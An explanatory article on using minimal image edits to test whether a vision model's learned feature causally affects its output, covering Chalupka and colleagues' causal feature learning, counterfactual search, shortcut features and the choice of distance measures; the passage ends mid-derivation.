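# Minimal image edits as a test of whether a vision model's learned feature is causal

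## Features, outputs and the difference between predicting and causing

A minimal image edit changes a picture just enough to give one of its features a chosen value. A feature here is any function of the image's pixels, such as average brightness, whether there is a horizontal bar, or whether snow lies behind an animal. Researchers use these edits to test whether a vision model (a program that takes an image and returns a label, score or decision as its output) responds to a feature, or whether the feature merely occurs in the same images as the response.

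Developers usually judge a model on images held back from the collection they trained it on. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that these images often carry the same accidental correlations as the training images, so a model that relies on the wrong feature can score well all the way to deployment. One of their examples is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, which predicted the label "horse" but had nothing to do with horses. Another is a pneumonia detector that relied on markers that differed from hospital to hospital.

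### The bar images

Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2014), in *Visual Causal Feature Learning*, built an artificial case small enough to work through by hand. Two hidden coins determine the contents of a noisy black-and-white image. The image contains a vertical bar (a complete column of black pixels) when coin H₁ lands heads, and a horizontal bar (a complete row) when coin H₂ lands heads. Some system then views the image and either shows a behaviour (T = 1) or does not (T = 0). Chalupka (2017), in *Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation*, suggests as an example a neuron firing well above its usual rate in the half second after the image appears.

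A horizontal bar in the image makes firing more likely. So does heads on coin H₁, by some route that does not run through the image at all. (Chalupka's gloss is that H₁ might stand for a tree nearby.)

Anyone who only records images and responses will find that both bars predict firing. Suppose, though, that the experimenter takes a pen to the images. Drawing in a horizontal bar raises the chance of firing. Drawing in a vertical bar does nothing, since the pen does not turn the coin over, and it was the coin that mattered. Chalupka's probabilities, restated here as chances of firing, make the gap visible:

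| Image contains | Chance of firing when the image turns up by itself | Chance of firing when an experimenter puts the image there |
|---|---|---|
| no bar | 0 | 0.17 |
| vertical bar only | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| horizontal bar only | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| both bars | 1 | 0.83 |

With these numbers, the horizontal bar is more strongly correlated with the behaviour than the vertical bar. The neuron fires on 83% of the images with a horizontal bar and 17% of those without, against 67% and 33% for the vertical bar. Chalupka and colleagues describe the two bars as equally strong correlates, which would be true if both middle entries of the first column were one half. The argument would still hold in that case, or if the vertical bar were the better predictor.

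### Seeing an image and putting it there

The last column of the table comes from an operation that Chalupka and colleagues write as man(I = i), for image manipulation. It sets the pixels to those of image i and leaves everything else as it was, including the hidden variables that would normally have produced the image. The picture changes and the world behind the picture does not. With h standing for the state of the hidden variables that also act on T,

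P(T | man(I = i)) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h).

For an image that turned up by itself, the corresponding sum is

P(T | I = i) = Σₕ P(T | i, h) P(h | i).

The two calculations differ only in the weight they give each hidden state h. An image that arose naturally is evidence about the hidden variables, so h gets the weight P(h | i). If an experimenter set the image, it isn't evidence about them, so h keeps its prior weight. For example, if an image with only a vertical bar is found in the data, we can infer that H₁ landed heads, and the chance of firing given heads and no horizontal bar is 1/3. If an experimenter set that image, heads and tails are still equally likely, so the chance is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1/3 = 1/6, the 0.17 in the table. Setting an image with no bars gives the same sum.

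A barometer's needle likewise predicts the weather well because air pressure affects both, but pushing the needle with a finger does not change the weather. Seeing the needle may well cause somebody to pack an umbrella, though. Whether a feature is a cause therefore depends on which output is being considered.

Two images i and j belong to the same causal class if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)), meaning that showing either one has the same effect. In the bar example, images with a horizontal bar form one causal class and images without one form the other. The visual cause is the variable whose value identifies the causal class, here the presence of a horizontal bar. Grouping images by P(T | I = i) instead gives four of what Chalupka and colleagues call observational classes, one per row of the table. The spurious correlate is the variable that distinguishes the observational classes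 within a single causal class, here the presence of a vertical bar. Less formally, a spurious correlate is a feature that predicts the output in the data, but changing it alone does not change the output.

In the table, each of the two causal classes contains two of the four observational classes. Chalupka and colleagues prove that observational classes nest inside causal ones for almost all models of this form (the exceptions have measure zero). So in practice one experiment per observational class is enough to sort every image into its causal class, and the bars need only four experiments however many images there are.

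### When the system is a neural network

A trained network removes one of the difficulties. The scene affects the network's output only through the image, so P(T | i, h) is simply P(T | i), the sum over h drops out, and P(T | man(I = i)) equals P(T | I = i). The same pixels have the same effect whether they came from a camera or an editing program. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019) rely on the same fact in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*. Chalupka and colleagues even call any standard labelled image collection causal data already, because people assigned the labels in an experimental setting.

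Taken strictly, this means that a network has no spurious correlates, because every observational class is also a causal class. Spurious correlation becomes a problem again when people ask about the effect of a feature, such as "contains a car", rather than one exact grid of pixels, because features occur together. Goyal and colleagues imagine a collection of images in which the presence of cars and the presence of bicycles correlate at 0.8. A classifier's bicycle score will then tend to be higher on images with cars, whether or not the cars contribute to it. To find out whether they do, someone has to remove the cars from the images and run the classifier again. Only the informal sense of "spurious correlate" is therefore useful for networks.

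Goyal and colleagues also ran the experiment on their own images, each showing one red or green bar that the network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. In the training images, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. Given enough training data, the network's prediction stayed the same when only the bar's colour changed, so the causal effect of colour was zero. TCAV, a method that scores how much a human-named concept matters to a class, nevertheless gave colour a score of 1.0. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class caused the high score.

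Networks may not generally find the right feature. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) trained networks on data with two features, and varied separately how well each feature predicted the label and how easily a network could extract it. When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks favoured the one that was easier to extract. In one version, each image showed a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, favoured the circle when it was larger, even in cases where the square predicted the label better. Goyal's network had a perfect predictor in the bar's orientation, which may be why it could drop colour. The correlation between a feature and the labels is a poor guide to what the network uses.

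Choosing the best predictor from a list of candidate features doesn't help much either. *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning* (Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser, 2020) extended the bar images with circles and rectangles. Only vertical bars and circles caused the behaviour, but circles also made rectangles more likely. A ResNet-18 trained on 5,000 such images reached 81% accuracy on new ones. Sani and colleagues then deliberately left circles off the list of candidates, so nothing on the list explained why rectangles correlated with the network's output, even though the common cause was visible in the images. A causal discovery algorithm, which infers causal structure from patterns of statistical independence, correctly marked rectangles as associated with the output through an unmeasured common cause. That inference rests on assumptions about how independence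 reflects causation, and Sani and colleagues note that simulated interventions, where possible, may be more informative still.

Suppose somebody trains a network to predict the neuron's firing from the original bar images. The vertical bar carries information about coin H₁, so a good predictor will use it. The bar is then a spurious correlate of the neuron's firing but a cause of the network's output. The copyright tag had the same dual role. An edit test on a model tests whether a feature affects the model's output, so a feature can pass even if it should not influence the decision.

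Researchers still dispute whether image networks rely more on shape or texture, the best-known question of this kind. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) reports an experiment that suppressed one kind of information at a time. A ResNet-50 network kept 80% of its original performance with texture suppressed and 83% with global shape suppressed, which suggests no strong reliance on texture. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) objects that such losses depend both on how much the network relies on a feature and on how much useful information each operation destroys. When blurring and grid distortion were compared over a range where they did similar damage, the measured reliance on texture was stronger. The objection seems right, and it applies to any test whose edits degrade the whole image by an uncontrolled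 amount.

### What "learned feature" can mean

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that results are hard to compare because researchers use the word "feature" for different quantities. Researchers call at least three different things a learned feature.

A learned feature can be a fitted copy of the system's response. Chalupka and colleagues train a small neural network to predict P(T | man(I = i)) for any image, and the learned feature is the function the network computes. Nobody has to think of a feature such as "horizontal bar" in advance. However, the copy may not match the system's response, especially on images unlike those used to fit it.

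A feature can also be an attribute that people named beforehand, such as "has a curved beak" or "effusion in the lung". Sani and colleagues treat each attribute as an unknown function of the pixels plus some noise. A person or a trained detector supplies a number for the attribute, called the feature reading, which can be wrong. For chest X-rays, they took the readings from the text of radiologists' reports. The meaning of such a feature is reasonably clear from the start, but we don't yet know whether the model under test uses it.

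A feature can also be a single unit inside the network, or a direction in the space of the network's internal activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in that space that should change the related behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. This does not always happen. Joshi and colleagues cite work on the language model BERT in which a simple classifier identified parts of speech from the internal activations with over 97% accuracy, but removing that information barely affected the model's performance. The meaning of an internal feature is also uncertain. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, found that the patch of an image where such a feature is most active is often not the patch that drives it. For example, one feature that seemed to represent an open mouth also depended on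 eyes and a nose.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) studies a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars, using a public dictionary of 6,144 directions. The direction most active on these images was one for trains, which doesn't help tell the two classes apart. Ranking the directions by how many edits along them flipped the classifier's decision instead identified one named "rail tracks", with 40 verified flips. The edited images also showed that this name was too broad, because the decision depended on a central view down a receding track, not on rails anywhere in the picture.

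Changing an internal activation directly shows what the later layers do with it. Editing the image can change the activation only through the pixels, so it also tests whether anything in a picture can produce that change.

### Pixels make up a feature

Chalupka and colleagues argue that the black pixels constitute the horizontal bar rather than cause it, as the atoms of a table constitute the table. It must be possible to manipulate a cause and its effect at least somewhat independently, and nobody can change the bar without changing at least one pixel.

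Goyal and colleagues' diagrams are consistent with this, although their arrows run from "car" to the image. "Car" in those diagrams means the object in the street, which causes the pixels by way of light and a camera. Whether the image contains a car is a function of the pixels. In the bar example, the object corresponds to the coin and the function to the bar.

Because features are made up of pixels, the same feature can be edited in many ways. A horizontal bar can be added in any row, and countless images contain one, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing among them. Features can also share pixels. Adding a horizontal bar to a white ten-by-ten image darkens it by a tenth, so if the system under test responds to brightness, the edit changes both the bar and a second feature that affects the response. For this reason, Chalupka and colleagues count a manipulation as an intervention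 on the visual cause only if it keeps the spurious correlate at its old value. Removing a bar can require changing far fewer pixels than adding one. A bar is a complete row of black pixels, so whitening any one of them removes it. Chalupka's ideal edit whitens a single pixel that isn't part of a vertical bar, so that any vertical bars stay intact.

### The test in outline

Applied to a bar image and some model, the test has four steps.

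1. Read the feature. The detector reports, say, that the image has no horizontal bar.
2. Search for the edit: among all images in which the detector would report a horizontal bar, find the one closest to the original. The rule that returns this image is the manipulator function.
3. Show the edited image to the model.
4. Compare the model's output on the edited image with its output on the original.

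When the system is a neuron rather than a network, the experimenter has to show both images, more than once each. This gives 0.17 without the bar and 0.83 with it. The recorded response to an image with only a vertical bar can't serve as the baseline, because it is 0.33 and part of that comes from the coin. These precautions are unnecessary for a network with fixed weights and no randomness, since it returns the same output each time for the same pixels.

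*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies the same sequence to a model that answers questions about pictures in words. When asked what decade a street photograph came from, the model answered the 1950s and gave the cars as its main reason. An image editor was then instructed to replace all the cars with ones from the late 1990s, and the model was asked again. This time its explanation cited a silver sports car from the 1990s. With a written instruction, the editing program determines how much else in the street changes, whereas a search for the closest image measures that change.

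## Searching for the closest image with a chosen feature value

The search for an edit needs an image i, a feature reading C that assigns a number to any image, and a distance measure d. Chalupka and colleagues define the manipulator function as

M(i, k) = the image j that minimises d(i, j) among all images with C(j) = k.

In a ten-by-ten bar image with one complete black row, whitening any pixel in that row removes the bar. If k is "no horizontal bar" and d counts the pixels that differ, ten images tie at a distance of 1. The definition treats tied images as equivalent, so the manipulator can return any of them. If a vertical bar crosses the row, one of the ten edits whitens the shared pixel and breaks both bars, and the definition allows that edit too. To add a horizontal bar, the manipulator completes whichever row already has the most black pixels. If that row has three black pixels,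 the distance is 7.

Chalupka and colleagues choose the closest image, hoping that nothing else in the picture changes. They call this a heuristic because the search doesn't check whether the spurious correlate has kept its value. For the distance d, they use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the images' pixel values, and they consider the choice of distance crucial to the quality of the edits.

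### A search that a computer can run

The bars are easy because anyone can state what makes a horizontal bar. When the reading comes from a trained network, nobody has a list of the images whose reading equals k. Trying every image is hopeless, since there are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of ten by ten pixels. Chalupka and colleagues therefore stop requiring that the reading equal k exactly and minimise a weighted sum over all images j:

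(1 − α) |C(j) − k| + α d(j, i)

The first term measures how far the reading is from its target, and the second measures how far the image is from the original. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 0, distance from the original has no effect, so any image with the right reading is a solution, however little it resembles the original. At α = 1, only distance matters, so the solution is the original image. For values in between, bringing the reading one unit closer to its target offsets (1 − α)/α units of added distance from the original.

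Suppose the reading climbs steadily from 0 to a target of 1 as the image moves two units in some direction. Each unit of movement then lowers the first term by 0.5(1 − α) and raises the second by α, which reduces their sum if α is below one third. A small difference in α can therefore determine whether the search edits the image at all. At α = 0.3 the minimum is an image with exactly the target reading, while at α = 0.4 it is the original image.

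A network's reading does not usually rise so steadily. The standard way to minimise such a sum is gradient descent. It calculates how the sum would change with each pixel's brightness, shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the sum, and repeats. This requires C to be differentiable, meaning that its slope is defined everywhere, and neural networks are suitable. Gradient descent stops at a local minimum, an image that no small change improves, even if a much better image lies further away.

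A perfect detector of horizontal bars would be about the worst case for this search. Its reading stays at 0 while a row goes from three black pixels to nine, then jumps to 1 with the tenth. Small steps away from the original increase the distance without changing the reading, so the search never gets started. A trained network's reading is more likely to rise gradually as a row fills up. That gives the search a slope to follow, although the slope may lead to a row that needs more pixels changed than another row would. Chalupka claims only that the procedure approximates the manipulator function up to local minima. The search may therefore return a large edit, or none, even when a small one exists.

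### Setting a target for the decision instead

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, use nearly the same formula for another purpose. They want to tell somebody whom a bank's model has refused a loan what would have had to be different, for example an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. With x for the original data, x′ for the altered data, f for the model and y′ for the desired output, they solve

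min over x′, max over λ, of λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Dividing the earlier sum by α shows that λ corresponds to (1 − α)/α, but λ isn't fixed in advance. Maximising over λ makes the penalty infinite for any output that misses the target, so in theory this is equivalent to the exact search. In practice, Wachter and colleagues solve for x′, increase λ, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target.

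λ has to keep increasing because the formula squares the gap between the output and the target, and a squared penalty becomes very weak near the target. In the steady-climb example, the search would stop 1/λ short of the target, so the output reaches 0.9 with λ = 10 and 0.99 with λ = 100. The absolute value that Chalupka and colleagues use doesn't have this problem, at least when the output climbs steadily.

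Wachter and colleagues reduce the risk from local minima by starting the search several times from random values of x′ and keeping the best result. The other minima can serve as alternative explanations for the person who was refused.

The search can return impossible values for inputs that must be either 0 or 1, such as black-and-white pixels. "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" reports this problem in a small network trained to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. When the search looked for the change that would produce an average predicted grade, the results included race values of 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0. The paper solves this by running the search once with race fixed at 0 and once at 1, then keeping the closer solution. This works well for one variable, but a hundred black-or-white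 pixels would require 2¹⁰⁰ runs.

The more important difference is which quantity the search tries to bring to a target value. Wachter and colleagues set a target for the model's output, so a successful search changes the decision by construction, and the question is what else changed. In a feature test, the experimenter sets a target for the feature's value and doesn't know beforehand what the output will do. Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, since each explanation describes only some of the ways to reach a different decision. An experimenter interested in one particular feature therefore does better to set the target for that feature.

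### Learning from failed edits

Chalupka and colleagues learn C together with the manipulator function, by editing images and testing the edited images on the real system. They begin with a set of images labelled with their causal effect, P(T | man(I = i)), and then repeat five steps.

1. Train a network C on the labelled images.
2. Draw Q images at random from the data, and give each a target value different from its present label.
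3. For each image, minimise the weighted sum to find an edit that the current C places at the target value.
4. Show the Q edited images to the real system and record its responses.
5. Add the edited images to the data, labelled with those responses, and go back to step 1.

The real system might be a neuron, a group of people or a piece of software. Each round requires Q experiments, or more if the system's response is partly random.

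An edit fails when C gives the edited image the target value but the real system does not respond accordingly. For example, the network's reading might be "horizontal bar" for any row with eight black pixels out of ten, because no training image contained such a row. The closest image with that reading will then have a row of eight, and the neuron will respond as if there were no bar. The data now contain a row of eight labelled "no bar". Retraining on this example should lower the network's reading for such a row, so the next search has to add more pixels. Retraining on a successful edit changes the network much less, because its reading was already right.

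The search tends to find these mistakes because it minimises distance. If C wrongly accepts an incomplete bar, the search returns one, because an incomplete bar requires a smaller change to the image than a complete one. Chalupka and colleagues took some inspiration from uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples a network classifies with the least confidence and has them labelled. Their loop can also find images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. They note that one could see the loop as a way of making a classifier robust to adversarial edits.

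They track progress with two measures. Writing A(j) for the real system's response to image j, the manipulation error in one round is

MErr = (1/Q) Σ |A(edited image) − target value|,

which is simply the fraction of failed edits when all the values are 0 or 1. The average manipulation distance is

MDist = (1/Q) Σ d(original image, edited image).

Either measure is easy to satisfy alone. Replacing every picture with the same image of a horizontal bar would add the bar without error, and returning every picture unchanged would keep the distance at zero. Chalupka and colleagues suggest stopping the loop when one or both measures reach a desired level.

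### Labelling the first images

The loop needs labelled images before any edits exist. Showing thousands of images to a neuron, several times each, would take a very long time, so Chalupka and colleagues reuse records of images that occurred naturally. They run one experiment per observational class and label every image in the class with the result. In the bar example, a vertical bar does not affect the label, so training on these labels does not reward a network for detecting one.

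The classes still have to be found. CFL, a program for causal feature learning, does this in two stages, according to the *Background* page on the bar images in its documentation. It first estimates the probability of the response for each image, then clusters images with similar estimates. It should find four clusters for the bar images.

Giving a whole observational class the same label is safe as long as the class lies inside a single causal class. This is true for almost all models, a result called the Causal Coarsening Theorem. If two images i and j have different effects, their predictions can still be equal, because predictions and effects weight the hidden states differently, but only if the probabilities of the hidden states satisfy an exact polynomial equation. The solutions have no volume in the space of possible probabilities, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. "Almost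 all" means all models except a set with zero volume, which probabilities picked at random would have no chance of landing in.

An exception is easy to construct. Suppose the neuron always fires when the image has a horizontal bar and coin H₁ landed heads, fires half the time when only one of these is true, and otherwise never fires. Among naturally occurring images, those with only a vertical bar and those with only a horizontal bar both have a firing rate of 0.5, so they belong to the same observational class. When an experimenter sets the image, the rates are 0.25 for vertical-only images and 0.75 for horizontal-only images. Labelling the whole class from one experiment would therefore mislabel half of it. With the probabilities that Chalupka and colleagues used, the two kinds of image fall into different observational classes and the theorem applies.

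The tie has to be exact. If one of the two rates were 0.51, there would be two classes and two experiments. With limited data, though, a near tie causes as much trouble as an exact one, because it takes roughly 20,000 images of each kind to tell 0.50 from 0.51 reliably. The fact that exact ties have zero volume is therefore little guarantee that an experimenter won't run into the problem.

The theorem published in 2015 also contained an error, which Chalupka credits Jiji Zhang with finding. The original version covered all models with a given set of observational classes. But putting two images in the same observational class assumes a tie between them, and that tie could be a coincidence. The corrected version holds fixed the causal classes and a "confounding partition", which groups two images together if every hidden state is equally likely to produce either of them. Among models that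 share both groupings, the exceptions have measure zero. Chalupka acknowledges that users of the method have to assume that ties are not coincidental. When many images have the same response rate, the explanation should be that they share a feature.

In *Causal Macro Variables*, Eberhardt also lists the conditions that the variables have a finite number of values and that there is no causal feedback. The first condition would exclude continuous outputs such as a class score. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (2025) extends the theorem to continuous variables by dividing them into intervals. Whether two images count as having the same response then depends partly on where the interval boundaries fall.

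None of this is necessary when testing a network with fixed weights, because running the network once gives the label. The theorem saves work when the system is slow to query and something other than the image may affect its output.

### Adding and removing bars

Chalupka and colleagues first tried the loop on the bar images, in an experiment they called GRATING. Each image had at most one bar in each direction, and random noise filled about 3% of the pixels. They labelled the images by the method above and trained a network with one hidden layer of 100 units. They then ran the loop, which they modified slightly because the pixels could only be black or white. Some edits had to add a horizontal bar and others had to remove one.

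In the first round, almost 40% of the edits failed, even though the network had been trained on causal labels that already ignored the vertical bar. Correct labels on the training images were not enough to make the edits reliable. The sparse noise may be part of the reason. In a ten-by-ten image with this much noise, a given row would contain exactly eight black pixels in fewer than one in a billion images, so the network would have had no training examples of nearly complete bars.

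By the twentieth round, only 6% of edits failed. The average distance hardly changed, but the edits changed far fewer irrelevant pixels. Presumably the early edits changed about as many pixels in total, but more of them in the wrong places. Sample images from Chalupka and colleagues show that the manipulator also came to ignore the vertical bar, despite its strong correlation with the response. The failure rate does not measure this, because an edit that added a horizontal bar and damaged a vertical one would still count as a success.

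The experimenters wrote the rule for the response themselves, so they could check every edit against the known cause. They didn't need a laboratory for the experiments in step 4, and it was clear what counted as a horizontal bar.

### Turning a 9 into a 0

In their second experiment, Chalupka and colleagues edited images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and had people judge whether the edits had worked. The system under test was a human observer, and the response was whether the observer saw a particular digit. They trained ten networks, each to separate one digit from the other nine. Each network learned from 5,000 images, half of them showing its digit, and then edited 1,000 of these. The edits had to make images of the digit stop resembling it and turn images of other digits into it.

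They mixed the resulting 10,000 images and sent them to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers typed the digit they saw, or a question mark if they couldn't guess. Five workers judged each image and the majority answer became its label, so one round required 200 workers with 250 images each. The labelled edits then joined the training data for the next round of networks.

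The error fell from round to round, as it had with the bars, but this time the average distance grew. Chalupka and colleagues explain that a successful edit has to change substantial parts of a digit, such as continuous strokes. The first networks accepted small alterations that did not convince people. Each round of answers trained the networks to reject some of these alterations, so the closest image that a network would accept was further from the original. In samples from successive rounds, the new digit's strokes gradually replace the old digit's.

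An increase in average distance can indicate improvement, because the average in an early round includes many edits that are small only because they failed to reach the chosen feature value. A comparison of how little two manipulators change images should include only successful edits, preferably of the same images.

Success at creating a digit shows more about what the network has learned than success at removing one. To turn a 9 into a 0, the network has to produce something that most people read as a 0. It can make a 9 stop looking like a 9 just by spoiling the image, because a question mark from most of the workers presumably counts as "not a 9". The penalty on distance discourages heavy damage but doesn't eliminate this difference.

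### Why a successful edit is evidence

Chalupka and colleagues claim that if a manipulator uses a given network C and produces the desired effect, this is strong evidence that C is the visual cause. The evidence depends on using C to select the edit and the real system to test whether it worked. If C were also used to test the edit, every completed search would count as a success, because the search stops at an image to which C gives the target value.

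Suppose someone had trained C on the raw firing rates from the bar example, without running any experiments. Its reading would be 0 for an image with no bars and 0.33 for one with only a vertical bar. To raise the reading from 0 to 0.33, the manipulator would draw a vertical bar, but the neuron would fire no more often than before. C could predict firing in the original data very well and still fail like this every time. Because the test can fail this way, a success is evidence that the feature is causal.

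Each round also uses new edited images, which the network has not trained on when the real system judges them. Memorising earlier answers therefore does not explain the 6% failure rate in the last round of GRATING. But the original images come from the training data, so the failure rate might be higher on unfamiliar images.

Successful edits are not enough to show that C is the visual cause, which by definition contains all the causal information in the image. In the images that Sani and colleagues made, vertical bars and circles both caused the behaviour, so a C that detected only circles could produce many successful edits while missing the bars. An edit may also succeed because of something else it changed.

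To test a feature named in advance, the loop must be changed so that people label the edited images used to retrain the detector, judging whether each one contains the feature. The model's outputs should be kept for the test itself. Chalupka and colleagues train C on the system's answers because they want it to copy the system's response. If a detector for horizontal bars were trained this way on a model that actually responds to brightness, drawing a bar would often fail to change the model's output. The experimenter needs to know about these failures, but the loop would treat each one as an error in the detector and correct it, until the detector measured brightness and the edits began to work. The experimenter would then have a successful manipulator and might still call its feature "horizontal bar".

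## How the distance measure determines the edit

In a black-and-white image, every changed pixel changes by the same amount, so counting the changed pixels and measuring the straight-line distance rank all possible edits in the same order. In a photograph, pixels can change by different amounts, so which image is closest depends on whether one large change counts for more or less than many small ones. Chalupka says the right distance depends on the task and suggests alternatives to the straight-line distance, such as the distance between two images' representations inside a trained network.

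### Pixel distances

Most searches use some member of the Lp family. If δᵢ is the change in pixel i, the Lp distance is

(Σ |δᵢ|^p)^(1/p).

The larger p is, the more a big change to one pixel costs compared with small changes to many.

- L0 counts the pixels that change, no matter by how much. (It is a limiting case and strictly speaking not a norm.)
- L1 adds up the sizes of the changes. Changing one pixel by 0.5 costs as much as changing ten pixels by 0.05.
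- L2 is the straight-line distance. Here the single change of 0.5 costs about three times as much as the ten small ones.
- L∞ is the largest change to any pixel. Once one pixel has changed by 0.5, changing all the others by up to 0.5 costs nothing extra.

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the literature on explaining decisions through altered inputs and found that L1 was the most common distance measure. L1 tends to produce sparse edits, which change few of the inputs. L0 favors sparsity more directly, but it has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow.

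Suppose an image has 100 pixels, all black (0). A detector for some object adds up the brightness of the ten pixels where the object would be, plus a tenth of the brightness of each of the 90 background pixels. Each edit in the table raises this reading from 0 to 1 with the smallest possible change under its own distance measure.

| Distance | Change to each object pixel | Change to each background pixel | Total change in the background |
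|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 for any one pixel, 0 for the rest | 0 | 0 |
| L1 | any split that adds up to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| L1.5 | 0.099 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| L2 | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0.83 |
| L∞ | 0.053 | 0.053 | 4.74 |

If the model responded only to the total brightness of the background, an experimenter using L1 would correctly find that the object has no effect, but one using L∞ would see a large response and might attribute it to the object.

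Under an Lp distance with p above 1, the change in a pixel is proportional to its weight in the reading raised to the power 1/(p − 1). That power is 1 for L2 and 2 for L1.5. A background pixel with a tenth of another pixel's weight gets a tenth of that pixel's change under L2, but only a hundredth under L1.5.

### L1, L1.5 and L2 on photographs

In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues compared three of these distances on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They set a maximum distance from the original and searched within it for the image to which a classifier gave the highest probability of a chosen class. For L1.5, each step of the search approximates the log-probability by a linear function of the pixels, finds the best edit for that function with the power rule (with a limit at black and white), and moves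 the image part of the way towards the result. They used a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes, because edits for an ordinary ResNet-50 raised the probability without adding anything recognisable.

The L1 edits turned isolated pixels unnatural colours, and the L2 edits changed the background as well as the object. When the search turned a Samoyed into a Pomeranian, the change lay on average 78 pixels from the dog under L2, 3 pixels from it under L1.5 and practically on it under L1. But the L1 edit raised the classifier's confidence in "Pomeranian" to only 0.33, compared with 0.94 for L1.5 and 0.99 for L2. Across 2,048 images with a marked object, 57% of the L2 change fell on the object.

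Eighteen machine-learning researchers then judged edits of 94 images. They found 38% of the L1.5 edits realistic, against 34% for L2 and 24% for L1. Boreiko and colleagues give a p-value of 0.02 for the difference in realism between L1.5 and L2, which may overstate the evidence because the same 18 people each judged many images. The researchers described 49% of the L1.5 edits as subtle yet understandable, against 42% for L2 and 35% for L1. L1.5 and L2 introduced meaningful features of the new class about equally often, at 63% and 64%.

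The Fréchet Inception Distance compares images statistically with real photographs, and a lower score is better. After extra training had made the network robust under several distances at once, the scores were 14.8 for L1.5, 15.5 for L2 and 22.6 for L1. Before that training, L2 scored better than L1.5 (15.6 against 16.4), so 1.5 is not the best value of p for every network.

The maximum distance also differed, at 400 for L1, 50 for L1.5 and 12 for L2. These limits are hard to compare because an L2 limit of 12 allows only 144 colour values to go from one extreme to the other, while the L1 limit allows 400, but an L2 edit of size 12 spread thinly over a large photograph can add up to far more total change than L1 permits. Part of the difference between the edits may therefore come from the limits rather than from the distance measures themselves.

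Edits that stay on the object are easier to interpret, but a model may depend on the background. Edits found by the L1.5 search for the class "white shark" often added a grid, in one case without a shark. Many training photographs of white sharks show parts of a diver's cage. A search that allowed changes only to the object could have missed this association.

For the apple class "Granny Smith", the edits repeatedly added marks that looked like text. Boreiko and colleagues checked the class's 1,300 training images and found 90 with a watermark, 53 of them from the same stock-photo company. They then added that company's watermark to the test images. The share of the classifier's "Granny Smith" answers that were correct fell from 61% to 44%, and for an ordinary ResNet-50 it fell from 90% to 53%. The watermark experiment is better evidence than the edits that suggested it, because it changed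 only the watermark and didn't depend on a distance measure.

### Distances based on perception

Pixel distances often disagree with people about which images look alike. Moving a full-width horizontal bar down one row in a ten-by-ten image changes 20 pixels, while breaking the bar changes only one.

Two common alternatives are designed to match human judgement more closely. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the average brightness, contrast and pattern of small patches at the same position in both images. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, feeds both images to a trained network and measures the distance between the resulting internal activations.

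Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, scored the same edits under L1, L2, SSIM and LPIPS. They edited 560 brain scans that a classifier had labelled tumour-free until it reported a tumour. An edit succeeded only if it also stayed within a stated distance of the original. Their own method picks a small region and moves its pixel values towards values from a scan the classifier labelled as showing a tumour. It succeeded on 85% of the scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and equally often within an SSIM distance of 0.2.

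They compared it with a generative adversarial network, a kind of image generator, which flipped the decision on most of the scans. Under L1 and L2, however, the network's success rate was zero, because an edit counted only if it stayed within a maximum distance of the original, and none did. Kelly and colleagues had set that maximum at the 99th percentile of the distances between pairs of images in the collection, so every edited scan was further from its original, in pixel terms, than nearly all pairs of scans are from each other.

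The distance limit also affected which method was most successful. On 277 images of skin lesions, the paper's method did best under strict limits, with 67% success within an LPIPS distance of 0.48. Under looser limits, the generators did better by replacing much of the picture.

Kelly and colleagues still used L2 inside their search because they wanted a transparent method, and LPIPS depends on a network that is as hard to inspect as the classifier. Another risk is that an adversarial edit may fool the LPIPS network just as it fools a classifier.

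### How correlations in the data enter the edit

Some distances depend on which images are common in the data. The consequences are easiest to work out for a linear feature. Let x be the list of an image's variables, w·x the feature reading, δ the edit and t the amount by which it should raise the reading. Take the squared distance to be

δᵀM⁻¹δ,

where M is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. The larger M is along some direction, the cheaper it is to move that way. If M is the identity matrix, this is the squared L2 distance.

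To find the closest edit, minimise δᵀM⁻¹δ subject to w·δ = t. Setting the gradient of δᵀM⁻¹δ − 2λ(w·δ − t) to zero gives M⁻¹δ = λw, so δ = λMw. The condition w·δ = t then requires λ = t/(wᵀMw), and the closest edit is

δ = tMw / (wᵀMw).

A second variable v·x changes by v·δ, so the side effect is

t · vᵀMw / (wᵀMw).

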